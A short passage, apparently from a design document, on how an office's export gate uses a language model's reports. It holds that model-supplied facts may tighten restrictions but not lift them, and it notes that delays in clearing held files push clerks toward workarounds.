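| Send the notice after an unapproved export | Timer, with a model for the explanation | A standard notice can meet the deadline even if the model does nothing |
| Look for duties that the rules omit | Model and a person | There is no condition for a gate to test |

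The office should let a fact supplied by the model tighten a restriction but not lift it. If the model reports that a file looks medical, the gate can require encryption at once. If it reports that the file contains no personal data, the export should still wait for an official classification. A mistake by the model then causes an unnecessary refusal but can't release a file that the rules would otherwise protect. Someone has to clear the files that the gate holds back, and if that takes too long, clerks will start sending them by other means.
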